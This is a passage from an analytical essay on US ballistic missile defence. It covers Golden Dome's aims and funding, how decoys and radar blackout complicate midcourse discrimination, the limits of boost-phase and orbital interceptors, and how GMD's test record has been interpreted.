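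Even a poor defence could spoil such a plan. Suppose an attacker wants to land just one warhead. With no defence, it sends one. If the defence stops each warhead with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and the attacker sends two, there is a one-in-four chance that neither arrives. To be 95 per cent sure of landing at least one, it has to send five, and then there is an even chance that three or more get through. The attacker must therefore risk either an embarrassing failure, which might still provoke retaliation, or a much bigger strike than it intended.

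Costlow and Soofer also argue that an enemy may doubt that a president would use nuclear weapons but has no reason to doubt that the president would fire interceptors, a likelihood they put at "about 100 percent". They expect a president who could limit the damage from further attacks to have choices beyond "surrender or suicide" and to respond more firmly to the first attack.

Nobody knows how much of this would hold in a real crisis. Peters concedes that no country has tried to force another to negotiate in this way, though he considers the logic sound. The president, like the attacker, couldn't be sure that the interceptors would stop the next salvo, and so might be no bolder than before. An attacker that wanted a small, predictable strike could also choose a weapon that GMD's interceptors can't engage, such as a cruise missile launched from a submarine. Soofer would therefore add cruise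 missile defences around the most important military and civilian sites.

### How limited is a limited attack?

Lamb and Grego reply that even the smaller attacks on the advocates' list would be very hard to stop, because most would involve tens of warheads, and Russian and Chinese missiles would carry good countermeasures. If each of the 60 warheads in the coercive strike had one convincing decoy, the defender would need 480 interceptors instead of 240.

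This reply is strong against the 60-warhead example, but the example doesn't fit the advocates' own theory very well. Costlow and Soofer define a coercive strike as one small enough to avoid a response that the attacker would find too damaging. An attacker could hardly expect to avoid such a response after 60 nuclear explosions in the United States. The threat of retaliation for a strike that large would be highly credible, and interceptors would add little to it. Denial matters most for a strike of perhaps one to ten warheads. GMD already has enough interceptors to fire at that many, so the dispute is mainly about whether the interceptors could find the warheads among Russian or Chinese decoys.

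A defence built for 100 warheads would also be hard to present to China as limited, because it might stop whatever China could still launch after an American first strike. Chinese planners would have to consider this, whatever the United States said its interceptors were for. In 2023, Representative Seth Moulton, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked at what point interceptors meant for North Korea would provoke a response from Russia and China.

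Soofer rejects the idea that American defences set off arms races. He points out that after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, the American and Russian arsenals shrank by two-thirds. But the United States deployed only 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, so Russia had little reason to keep extra warheads to overcome them. The decline doesn't show how Russia or China would react to a defence ten times as large. Soofer also advises the United States to be as open as possible with both countries about its plans. That might reassure them about American intentions, but they would still have to plan for what the interceptors could do.

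Peters thinks that events have already proved the critics wrong. He says missile defences succeeded in Ukraine and the Middle East, and forced the attackers to change strategy and make costly changes to their weapons. Those defences mostly faced drones, rockets, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Their success is better evidence that defence can be useful in a long conventional war than that it can stop nuclear warheads from another continent.

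### Guarding missiles and leaders

Soofer also wants interceptors to protect American nuclear forces, both against the combined Russian and Chinese strike he fears and during a limited nuclear war with one of those countries. Such a war might deplete American forces so much that the other country would see an opportunity.

Missile silos are easier to defend than cities, because the defender can choose which ones to save. Suppose that an attacker aims two warheads at each of 400 American silos, and the United States has 100 perfect interceptors that can protect any of them. It can save 50 silos by stopping both warheads at each and giving up the rest, a strategy called preferential defence. If it spread the interceptors evenly, it would stop only one warhead at each of 100 silos, and the second would destroy the missile anyway. The attacker doesn't know which 50 silos the defender will choose,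 so it has to send more warheads at all 400 to overcome the defence. Adding a third warhead for every silo would take 400 more warheads and would only reduce the number of protected silos from 50 to 33.

Real interceptors would do worse, because they sometimes miss and short-range ones can protect only nearby silos. Soofer would use THAAD for the last layer of this defence, but it has not yet been tested against ICBM warheads. The United States also needs such a defence less than the example suggests, because its submarines at sea already provide a second strike that an enemy would struggle to destroy. Soofer's case is more persuasive if the defence is meant as insurance, in case two large opponents could one day coordinate or submarines became easier to find, than if it is meant to fix an urgent weakness.

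National leaders are much harder to defend. A few warheads aimed at Washington might be enough to kill the president and the people who would take over, and the defender can't sacrifice most of the city to save part of it. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would also arrive much sooner than missiles from Russia. But the defended area is small, and even an unreliable defence might discourage an enemy whose plan depended on preventing an order to retaliate.

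### How Golden Dome's aims narrowed

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 set a far more ambitious goal than Soofer's. It called for a defence against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which includes a full Russian attack. On 17 September 2026 General Guetlein gave the first public details of the Pentagon's plan. According to the Arms Control Association, he said the priority was defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a strike on the country's leaders.

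That is the aim of the first stage, which would connect existing systems by 2028. A second stage would be complete by 2035 and depend on newer technology, including lasers and other directed-energy weapons, better sensors and communications, and what Guetlein called "quantum". He has not abandoned the larger goal, but the first stage is close to the limited aims Soofer and Costlow proposed. It is narrower than Soofer's plan in one respect, because it does not prioritise stopping 100 Russian or Chinese warheads.

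The work so far fits the first stage. The programme's first large-scale tests checked its command systems and software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said they were also meant to try out new links between sensors and weapons. Seck's *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that the Army has set aside an air defence unit to support the programme.

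The Space Force is developing space-based interceptors, the most controversial part of the later plans, through an unusual prize competition with four milestones. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first, a set of ground tests. The tests covered spacecraft propulsion and sending data from sensors to interceptors, though not every company had to demonstrate the same things. For the second milestone, they must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will get an extra $40 million. If all 12 succeeded, the Space Force would pay about $1.55 billion, nearly half of the $3.2 billion it expects to award in total.

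The Space Force has hired the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory to give the competition technical direction, according to *Space Force Taps Johns Hopkins APL as Technical Direction Agent* (Bennet, 2026). Larger contracts to build a full constellation would follow only if Guetlein's office decided that such a constellation was feasible. A company can therefore win the prize for the second milestone well before anyone has shown that interceptors in orbit could stop an attack.

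### Who will pay for it

Guetlein said in March 2026 that Golden Dome would cost $185 billion over ten years, an average of $18.5 billion a year. That is far less than the $1.2 trillion over 20 years that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for a system that would carry out the whole executive order. Soofer's figure was lower still. He thought one per cent of the annual defence budget might be enough for his more limited aims, which would be about $11 billion a year at the level of spending that a Senate committee proposed for 2027.

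Congress approved the first large sum, $24 billion for missile defence, in July 2025, including $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors. It used budget reconciliation, which lets the majority party pass spending without votes from the other side. By August 2026 the Golden Dome programme had committed most of its money, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). That month the programme's head warned that "There is no Golden Dome" unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

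For 2027 Trump asked for about $18 billion more for Golden Dome, again through reconciliation. The Senate Republican leader, John Thune, indicated in September that this was unlikely to pass, and its chances worsened in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* (2026) reports that the $350 billion defence package Republicans had hoped to pass on their own appears doomed, and lists Golden Dome among the projects at risk.

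Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee have drafted a bill that would move $9.4 billion for Golden Dome into the regular defence budget, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. That is a little over half of the $17 billion requested, a figure reported by Lawrence (2026) in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The committee argues that reliance on one-off payments threatens the programme's success. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the stopgaps Congress passes when it fails to agree on a budget do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation.

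The draft also includes $32 billion for several years' production of other defensive interceptors, such as Patriot and THAAD, which the military uses mainly against shorter-range missiles. Congress has not passed the bill, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. Some Democrats want to pass another stopgap and leave the long-term decisions to the new Congress, which their party will control from January.

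## Whether an interceptor can find and reach its target

An interceptor is useful only if it can identify its target and reach it in time. During the boost phase the target is easy to identify, but interceptors are rarely close enough to reach it. During the midcourse phase the defender has 20 minutes or more but may not know which object to hit. By the terminal phase the atmosphere has begun to reveal which objects are decoys, but each battery can protect only the area around it.

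### Finding a warhead in space

The midcourse phase suits a defender because it is long and the warhead's path is easy to predict. Once a missile's engines stop, only gravity acts on the warhead, so the defender can use radar to calculate where it will be many minutes later. Interceptors have time to fly a long way to meet it, so a few sites can protect a whole country.

The lack of air also helps the attacker, because light balloons keep pace with the warhead and the defender can't tell the two apart by their paths. Sensors have to rely on differences in size, shape, temperature or motion, and an attacker can disguise all of these to some extent.

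The obvious way to hide a warhead is among decoys that look like it to radar, infrared and visible-light sensors, such as balloons made of aluminium-coated plastic. The attacker has to copy the warhead fairly well and might want to check the decoys in a flight test, which other countries could watch.

It may be easier to make the warhead look like a decoy than to make a decoy look like the warhead. Engineers call this anti-simulation. The attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases empty balloons alongside it. The balloons needn't resemble a bare warhead, or even one another. If they differ in shape, coating and temperature, the defender sees a collection of odd objects and has no reason to target one over another. A large balloon also gives the warhead some protection, because a kill vehicle could hit the balloon without striking the warhead squarely. The American Physical Society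 thinks a country might be able to test such balloons well enough on the ground, where nobody would see.

Debris can serve the same purpose. The missile's final stage travels with the warhead, and an attacker can break it into pieces, some of which would give a radar echo like the warhead's. North Korea has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage. A warhead that tumbles instead of spinning steadily is also harder to identify, because its brightness keeps changing.

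GMD's kill vehicle first detects these objects about a minute before impact, as points of light on its infrared sensor, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. It has to choose its target mainly by comparing what it detects with stored data on what its programmers expected.

The sensors would have to be extremely good to make up for the shortage of interceptors. Suppose North Korea fired ten missiles, each with one warhead and 20 convincing balloons, or 210 objects in all. If the sensors ruled out 90 per cent of the balloons, 20 balloons and ten warheads would remain, and GMD's operators would need 120 interceptors to fire four at each. The existing 44 would be enough only if the sensors ruled out at least 199 of the 200 balloons and none of the warheads.

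People have argued for decades about whether a country like North Korea could make decoys this good. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) examined the question for the system that became GMD. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a group at MIT organised the study, which concluded that the defence would fail against even limited attacks by new missile states. The panel assumed that a country's skill at making countermeasures would match its skill at making missiles, as one of the eleven members explained in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*.

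That premise is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that any particular country has developed working countermeasures. A balloon has to inflate properly in space and separate without giving the warhead away, and engineers who can build a rocket may still fail at this. American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile states would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles. North Korea said its multiple-warhead test in June 2024, which probably failed, included a decoy. It is clearly trying to develop countermeasures, and American planners could hardly count on it failing. Russia and China have worked on them for much longer.

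### Blinding the sensors

An attacker can also blind the defender's radars with the kind of high-altitude nuclear explosion that McNamara described. The explosion creates a cloud of ionised gas, which weakens and bends radar waves. In an example from the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km produces a cloud more than 400 km across. Within 15 minutes, the cloud stretches from below 300 km to nearly 1,000 km above the Earth.

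The loss of signal falls with the square of the radar's frequency, so a 10 gigahertz (X-band) radar loses about one four-hundredth as much as a 0.5 gigahertz (UHF) radar. GMD relies on large UHF radars for much of its tracking, and these could not follow objects in or behind the cloud. In 1963 the Pentagon studied ionised gas 10 to 100 times thinner than a nuclear explosion would produce, and UHF radars still misplaced objects by an average of 4 km. The apparent strength of the echoes varied by a factor of 10,000.

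X-band radars might track the objects for part of their flight, but the echoes would fluctuate, and telling warheads from decoys depends on small differences between echoes. The explosion would also light up the sky in infrared, perhaps enough to hide the warheads from the kill vehicles, though researchers have studied this effect less.

To cause a blackout, a small attacker must use up a warhead and time the others to pass while the cloud is still thick. The explosion in the example is at least four times as powerful as the largest that North Korea has tested, but the society still considers the method within the country's reach. Russia would lose little by using one warhead out of nearly 1,600. The cloud hinders only the defender, because warheads coasting through space need no radar.

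A simpler method is to attack the radars. The United States has two X-band radars in Japan, which North Korea's shorter-range missiles can reach. The United States also has a large floating X-band radar, normally kept in Hawaii, but it would have to be in the right place beforehand, and its field of view is too narrow to watch several missiles at once.

### What better sensors could add

*Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, makes the most careful case for optimism. Congress had asked the Council to compare boost-phase defence with the alternatives. Its committee called it a "hard fact" that "no practical missile defense system can avoid the need for midcourse discrimination", but judged that the United States could soon discriminate well enough to stay generally ahead of countries such as North Korea and Iran. The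 committee did not extend this judgement to Russia or China, and considered defence against large-scale attacks by either country impractical.

In the committee's method, X-band radars would watch the objects for several minutes while the approaching interceptor observed them with its own infrared sensor. If an object fooled the radar, its temperature might still reveal what it was, and vice versa. The operators would also fire interceptors one after another, an approach known as shoot-look-shoot, and use the data sent back by the first kill vehicle to choose a target for the next.

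Firing in two rounds also saves interceptors. Suppose each shot has an independent 50% chance of hitting. If the operators fire two interceptors, and fire two more only when both miss, they use an average of 2.5 per object instead of four, with the same chance of destroying it. GMD could then engage about 17 objects instead of 11. But the operators must be able to tell whether a shot has destroyed a warhead, and GMD has never tried this method in a test.

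Supporters of missile defence welcomed the committee's findings. A commentary in SpaceNews called the study one of the most significant on the subject, and contrasted it with critics who had treated decoys as an unsolvable problem. The committee was more cautious, and called its approach "by no means a certain solution". It also found that data from forty years of flight tests had not been analysed, and that nobody it met at the Missile Defense Agency could explain them.

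The Pentagon adopted only part of the advice. It built the Long-Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, Alaska, instead of a chain of new X-band radars. This radar can watch several missiles for a long time, but to save money it was designed to use a lower frequency, the S-band. An X-band radar could distinguish objects about three times closer together, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026). The Next Generation Interceptor should be better than today's interceptors at receiving data from other sensors in flight. Its several kill vehicles will let the defender hit more of the wrong objects and still have one left for the warhead, but they will not help to identify it.

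New sensors in space might also help. The Pentagon said in 2023 that it would not build a planned radar in Hawaii, and now seems to be concentrating on satellites. Satellites in low orbits could track a missile with infrared sensors and might also help to pick out the warhead. However, the United States cancelled an earlier satellite project in 2013, partly because its satellites would have been too far away to do this. Twenty-two small sensors on commercial satellites already monitor for the flash of a collision. They might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a burst balloon, but perhaps not from a piece of the rocket.

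Machine-learning classifiers could combine data from all these sensors and might detect patterns that people miss. A warhead inside a balloon is heavy and holds heat, so the balloon may wobble or cool differently from an empty one. But a classifier has to be trained on examples, and the defender is unlikely to know much about an enemy's decoys before an attack. The enemy could also change its decoys after the defender had trained the classifier. It could even remove some of the differences, for example by heating the empty balloons, and software can't detect a difference that isn't in the sensor data.

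In 2025 the American Physical Society concluded that the Missile Defense Agency had made little progress on discrimination, which means telling warheads from decoys. This is consistent with the National Research Council's optimism, which depended on changes that the Pentagon mostly didn't make. The two bodies agree on the physics but differ on whether a rich country that worked hard at the problem could stay ahead of a poor one, which nobody has yet tested.

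### The last seconds before impact

Published accounts differ on how soon the atmosphere exposes light decoys. The American Physical Society says this happens in the last ten seconds, while the National Research Council says the decoys slow noticeably well before then, between 100 and 70 km above the ground. The two figures may describe different points in the same process, since a radar could detect a balloon falling behind before the air had removed it completely.

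Even on the more generous account, the defender has very little time. If a warhead takes 40 seconds to fall from 100 km at a steady speed, it passes 70 km with 28 seconds left. A defender that waits for air resistance to separate the warhead from the decoys has less than 28 seconds to tell them apart, launch an interceptor and hit the warhead high enough to spare the target.

This is why each battery protects such a small area. Suppose a modern battery could protect everything within 24 km, the height Nike-X's Sprint interceptor could reach in ten seconds. This assumption is generous, because an interceptor has to climb as well as travel sideways. Covering the whole continental United States without gaps or overlaps would still take more than 4,000 batteries. Any affordable number would leave most of the country undefended, and the attacker could aim there.

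THAAD has a longer range because it intercepts higher, at 40 to 50 km and above. But to use that range, a defender has to launch earlier, when light decoys may still pass for warheads, and adding more batteries can't remove this trade-off.

An attacker also has ways to beat a terminal defence. It can build decoys heavy enough to fall like warheads, although each takes up weight that could have gone to a real warhead. It can make warheads swerve as they descend, as North Korea has done with some shorter-range missiles. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere could blind the defender's sensors here too. Terminal defence is therefore much better suited to the silos and command posts that Soofer wants to guard than to a whole country.

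### Catching a missile while its engines burn

The boost phase looks like the ideal time to intercept a missile. Wilkening (2004), in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, calls it "alluring" because the missile is bright, still carries its whole payload and is under great mechanical strain. Attackers also find it harder to devise countermeasures for this phase than for midcourse. Defense News' *As missile threats grow, don't give up on boost-phase defense* (2022) adds that the defender would need fewer interceptors for each attack.

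Reaching the target is difficult because the interceptor has so little time. The American Physical Society calculated the timing for North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. The times in the first four rows of the table below are measured from launch.

| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines stop | 289 seconds | about 170 seconds |
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
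| Earliest useful moment to fire | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Latest intercept that protects the continental United States | 260 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Time left for the interceptor to fly | 195 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Time left if officers take 30 seconds to decide | 165 seconds | 70 seconds |

The interceptor has to arrive well before the engines stop, because a missile gains much of its range in the final seconds. In Wright's example, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of 10,000 km still flies about 7,500 km if a hit stops its engine five seconds early. To stop it reaching Alaska from North Korea, the hit would have to come about 12 seconds early.

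As a rough guide, an interceptor that accelerates steadily to 5 km per second over 50 seconds covers about 850 km in 195 seconds, but only 375 km in 100 seconds. Some of that distance is vertical. Interceptors therefore have to be stationed close to the missile's path, which is difficult for missiles launched from North Korea.

The society imagined a launch from north-central North Korea, about 1 km from the Chinese border. A missile bound for Boston would head north over China almost at once. The United States couldn't expect to station interceptors in China or Russia, so it would have to launch them from ships on the Sea of Japan or aircraft above it, and they would have to chase the missile from behind. North Korea's defences would also keep those ships and aircraft at least 100 km, and perhaps 200 km, from its coast.

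A 5 km per second interceptor launched from a strip of sea could reach a Hwasong-15 aimed at Boston, provided that the interceptor was launched at once and North Korea's defences reached only 100 km. If they reached 200 km, almost none of the strip would be safe. A 4 km per second interceptor couldn't reach the missile from any safe position. The fastest interceptor that fits the launch tubes on Aegis ships flies at about 4.5 km per second. Los Angeles is easier to defend because a missile going there passes closer to the sea, and either the 4 or the 5 km per second interceptor could probably reach it.

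No position out of reach of North Korea's defences is close enough to intercept a Hwasong-18 aimed at Boston within 145 seconds, even with the faster interceptor and no time spent deciding whether to fire. If the missile is aimed at Los Angeles, an interceptor could reach it in time from a very small area, but only if those defences extend no farther than 100 km and the interceptor is fired immediately. Taking 30 seconds to decide would reduce the area's radius by about 135 km, which would eliminate the area entirely.

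The choice of launch site favours North Korea, because missiles fired from some other parts of the country would be easier to intercept. But North Korea can choose where to put its mobile launchers, and would have good reason to pick sites like this one. It also still has slower missiles. Its largest, the Hwasong-17, may burn for about 400 seconds. If so, the missile best able to carry several warheads would also be the easiest to intercept.

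### How solid fuel changed the argument

In 2004 it was reasonable to think that boost-phase defence might work against North Korea for some time. *Alternatives for Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Arthur and Samanta Roy, 2004), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, described a dispute over whether the system had to be able to stop solid-fuelled missiles. Some people thought that it would be obsolete before it was ready if it couldn't. Others thought that only highly developed countries would have such missiles for a long time, and that a simpler system would be useful in the meantime.

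Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol, well-known critics of midcourse defence who had both worked on *Countermeasures*, took the second side. They proposed putting interceptors on Predator B drones near North Korea. *An Airborne Defense Against North Korean ICBMs?* (Aftergood, 2018) reports that each drone would have carried two interceptors and that the system was meant to handle up to five launches at once. Garwin and Postol said the system needed no new technology and could be ready in 2020. Sankaran and Fetter also saw an advantage in airborne interceptors, which could threaten North Korea's missiles without threatening Russia's or China's ability to retaliate.

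North Korea flew the solid-fuel Hwasong-18 three times in 2023. Wells, Priedhorsky and colleagues (2024) then calculated in *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs* that drones could not defend the whole continental United States against it. Those who expected solid fuel to remain out of North Korea's reach were right for nearly two decades. A working system built soon after 2004 might have been useful for much of that time, but it would now have a large gap in its coverage.

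An interceptor that reaches the missile may still fail to stop it. The kill vehicle has to find the rocket's dim body beside its bright exhaust while the rocket accelerates and perhaps swerves. The collision may also leave the warhead intact. The warhead would then fall short of its target and might explode in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of range

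Russia and China can launch missiles from deep inside their territory, far from any ship or drone. Interceptors in orbit could pass over these places without permission, which is why Golden Dome's planners want them. But a satellite in low orbit can't stay above a launch site, because it travels at more than 7 km per second and circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, while the Earth turns underneath it.

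The American Physical Society estimates that an orbiting interceptor could reach a Hwasong-15 about 1,000 km away. A circle of that radius covers about 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so an interceptor that spread its time evenly over the globe would be in range of a given launch about 0.6 per cent of the time. The circles must also overlap to avoid gaps in coverage. The table below gives the society's estimates of how many interceptors would be needed in orbit to stop an attack from North Korea.

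| Missiles launched together | Interceptors fired almost automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Geometry explains most of the pattern. In these calculations an interceptor has 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only 120 seconds to reach the faster-burning Hwasong-18. Because it spends about 40 seconds accelerating to 4 km per second, it can travel only about half as far in the shorter time. Halving its range cuts the area it can cover to about a quarter, so the defender needs about four times as many interceptors to cover the same area. A 30-second delay reduces the range against a Hwasong-18 by about another 30 per cent, which roughly halves the area again.

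The number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the size of the attack because each interceptor can hit only one missile. Ten missiles launched together require ten interceptors in range at once, and the defender needs that many everywhere along the orbits. New interceptors come into range after about 200 seconds, so missiles launched at longer intervals are much easier to handle. At the same rate, the limited coercive strike of a dozen missiles would require about 19,000 interceptors if the missiles burned as quickly as the Hwasong-18 and came from one area. Missiles spread across a large country would require fewer, because different groups of interceptors could engage them.

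The assumptions mostly favour the defence: every interceptor works, the attacker uses no countermeasures, and the system doesn't protect Alaska or cities in the northern United States. Lamb and Grego estimate that protecting the whole continental United States against ten solid-fuelled missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors. However, satellites spend more time near the highest latitudes they cross, so choosing orbits to match the places where intercepts would occur might reduce the numbers by up to half. The defence would still need thousands of interceptors against ten solid-fuelled missiles.

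Waiting thirty seconds before firing more than doubles the size of the constellation, but operators would use the time to check that the launch was real and that the missile was dangerous. Against North Korea, they would often be firing into the space above China, where a mistake could have serious consequences. They might also waste their few available interceptors on a rocket that wasn't going to reach the United States.

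### Lighter satellites and faster decisions

In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton suggested making orbital defence more practical with a system called Brilliant Swarms, which would have up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kg each. Wright calculated that the kill vehicle alone would weigh about 95 kg, more than the whole satellite is supposed to weigh. The vehicle would weigh about 30 kg empty, including its sensors and thrusters, and the rest would be the propellant it needs to change its velocity by 2.5 km per second while homing in on the missile.

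The satellite also needs a rocket to push the kill vehicle out of its orbit. The mass of that rocket rises exponentially with the change in velocity it must provide, because the rocket has to accelerate the extra fuel too. Wright finds that an interceptor must weigh about 610 kg to change its velocity by 4.4 km per second, 1,775 kg for 6.6 km per second, and more than 14 tonnes for 9.9 km per second. The defender therefore has to choose between a modest number of very heavy satellites and a huge number of lighter ones.

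Even with 2,000 satellites spread evenly, each interceptor would have to reach targets about 510 km away. If the system took 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor would have 100 seconds to get there, and the complete satellite would weigh about 2.5 tonnes. If the system fired immediately, the satellite would weigh 855 kg, more than ten times the 80 kg of the heaviest version Booz Allen described. Leaving out the sensors for midcourse targets could make it slightly lighter, but nowhere near 80 kg.

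Wright also considered a compromise, a satellite weighing 240 kg. Two thousand of them could cover only 23 per cent of the sky at a latitude of 45 degrees, even if they fired immediately. An attacker could track the satellites and launch through the gaps, so Wright argues that partial coverage is useless in practice. This is convincing for a planned attack but less so for an accidental launch, which nobody would have timed to exploit the gaps. In that case, a 23 per cent chance of having an interceptor in range would be better than none.

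Booz Allen's presenters suggested that AI could track missiles well enough for the interceptors to fire very early. The American Physical Society agrees that machine learning and better sensors might save some time, though nobody has measured how much. The gain seems limited, because even if software eliminated the 15 seconds of tracking for a Hwasong-18, the geometry above suggests that a constellation of 1,600 could shrink only to about 1,200. Wright doubts that firing so early would be wise, because the first 45 seconds of a missile's flight give little information about its destination. The interceptor would have to carry more fuel to correct for a bad guess.

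### How an attacker could shorten the odds

The attacker can also cut the time available by building missiles that burn out faster. Bethe and colleagues made this argument against SDI, and Wright cites Pentagon studies which found that designers could cut an ICBM's burn time to less than a minute. If a missile burned out after 60 seconds, an interceptor fired at the earliest useful moment would have only 15 seconds to reach it. An interceptor accelerating at ten times the force of gravity would travel about 11 km in that time, so a constellation of any plausible size would be useless.

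Other methods don't need a new engine. An attacker could launch many missiles at once, or add cheap rockets without warheads that the defender can't tell from real missiles until it has launched its interceptors. A missile can start towards one city and veer towards another, or swerve to make the kill vehicle use up its fuel. Designers can also make it release its warheads while the last stage is still burning. Russia's newer Yars-M reportedly gives each warhead its own small engine, so the missile doesn't have to drop them off slowly, one by one.

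The satellites are also vulnerable to attack, because they follow predictable paths a few hundred kilometres up, where a short-range missile can reach them. An attacker could destroy those about to pass over its launch sites, or jam their communications, and then fire through the gap in coverage. Some supporters of these satellites answer that they could dodge. Wright replies that a small homing weapon would outmanoeuvre a satellite carrying a heavy interceptor.

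Advocates have a better reply in the case of North Korea, because every countermeasure takes money, testing and skill, and a small country may not manage several at once. A boost-phase layer also doesn't have to stop every missile if later interceptors get another chance. But the layers can interfere with each other. A hit that destroys the rocket but not the warhead may leave the warhead tumbling through a cloud of debris, which makes it harder for the next layer to intercept. The National Research Council advised the Pentagon to stop spending money on boost-phase systems, though it thought midcourse defence was worth improving.

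A laser would avoid the flight-time problem, since its beam arrives almost instantly. The American Physical Society estimates that a three-megawatt laser on an aircraft could disable a liquid-fuelled missile up to 600 km away, or a solid-fuelled one up to 300 km away, by holding the beam on it for 5 to 20 seconds. The laser the Navy is fitting to some destroyers has a fiftieth of that power. The society reports wide agreement that no laser will be able to destroy ICBMs in the boost phase within the 15 years its study covers. That period runs past 2035, the deadline for the lasers in Golden Dome's second stage.

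## What tests and wars show about interception rates

A success rate for missile interceptors is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. This applies to the rates of 90 per cent or more that advocates of missile defence often cite to argue that interceptors have now been proven in combat.

Israel's Iron Dome, the best-known example, stops artillery shells and home-made rockets with ranges of up to about 70 km. It is usually said to disable 80 to 90 per cent of the rockets it engages. The American Physical Society notes that this is only about 40 to 45 per cent of the rockets launched at the area it defends. The operators fire at roughly half of the rockets, mainly because the rest are heading for open ground. The higher figure is a fair guide to how safe a defended town is, since a rocket that lands in a field does little harm. But a defender facing nuclear weapons could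 rarely ignore a near miss, because a warhead that lands a kilometre or two off target can still destroy much of a city.

### Eleven hits in twenty tests

Nobody has fired GMD's interceptors in a war, so its record consists entirely of tests. The Missile Defense Agency held 20 intercept tests between October 1999 and December 2023, and the interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 (55 per cent). The first ten tests, up to February 2005, used prototypes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016). In the most recent test, in December 2023, an interceptor hit an intermediate-range target released from a cargo plane over the Pacific, the defence publisher Janes reported. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, an annual assessment by the Pentagon's independent testing office, lists no GMD intercept test between October 2024 and September 2025. In June 2025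 a radar tracked a real target, but the system only simulated an intercept.

The tests were much easier than stopping a real attack would be. Planners scripted them, and in every successful test they chose a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. Any decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the kill vehicle to use that difference to tell them apart. Nobody has tested GMD against more than one attacking missile at a time.

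Only two of the targets had the range of an ICBM. GMD hit the first in 2017. Vice Admiral Jim Syring, who ran the agency, said the test replicated a real threat, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. In 2019, the crew fired two interceptors at the second target, about 50 seconds apart, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. That is still the only test in which GMD has fired more than one interceptor at a target, although its operators would fire four or five in a war.

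Engineers have a good reason to begin with easy tests, since failures are easier to diagnose when a test is simple. But GMD's tests have stayed easy for 25 years. Each costs $200 million to $300 million, and the Missile Defense Agency wants them to succeed partly because it hopes successes will discourage other countries from building missiles. The Navy, by comparison, flies its Trident II missile about five times a year.

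The 55 per cent figure may be too low for today's interceptors against a simple target, because half of the tests used prototypes. It is probably much too high for a warhead hidden among good decoys, which GMD has never faced.

### How the same record became "100%"

In the 2025 film *A House of Dynamite*, the United States fires two interceptors at an ICBM heading for the Midwest, and both fail. The secretary of defence is furious to learn that a system costing tens of billions of dollars has only about an even chance of stopping a missile. The Missile Defense Agency objected in an internal memo that its interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Bloomberg reported the memo, and Senator Markey's office quoted it in a letter defending the film's accuracy.

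Both figures come from the same set of tests. Grego (2025) points out in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* that the agency had held only three intercept tests in the previous decade. All three succeeded, but that is weak evidence of near-perfect accuracy, because a system with a success rate of only 55 per cent would pass three tests in a row about one time in six.

Early test results still matter because older interceptors remained in the silos, though the agency could reasonably argue that improvements to the interceptors make recent tests more relevant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups* reports that around 2018, nearly half of the 44 interceptors carried a kill vehicle that had hit its target in two of four tests, the last of them in 2008. More than a third carried a later model that had also succeeded in half its tests.

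Officials disagree about what counts as a successful interception. In a 2006 test, the kill vehicle struck the target a glancing blow. The Missile Defense Agency recorded a hit, but the Pentagon's testing office scored the test as "no kill" because the target survived.

The film's double failure is plausible. If each interceptor has an independent 55 per cent chance of hitting, two will both miss about 20 per cent of the time. Four will all miss only about 4 per cent of the time, so the characters would have done better to follow GMD's usual practice of firing four. However, the chances may not be independent, because every shot can fail for the same reason if the sensors pick out the wrong object or the interceptors share a design flaw. If there were a one-in-five chance of such a failure, at least one of four interceptors would hit about 77 per cent of the time instead of 96 per cent. Grego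 notes that one of the film's interceptors suffers the same malfunction that caused three of GMD's real test failures.

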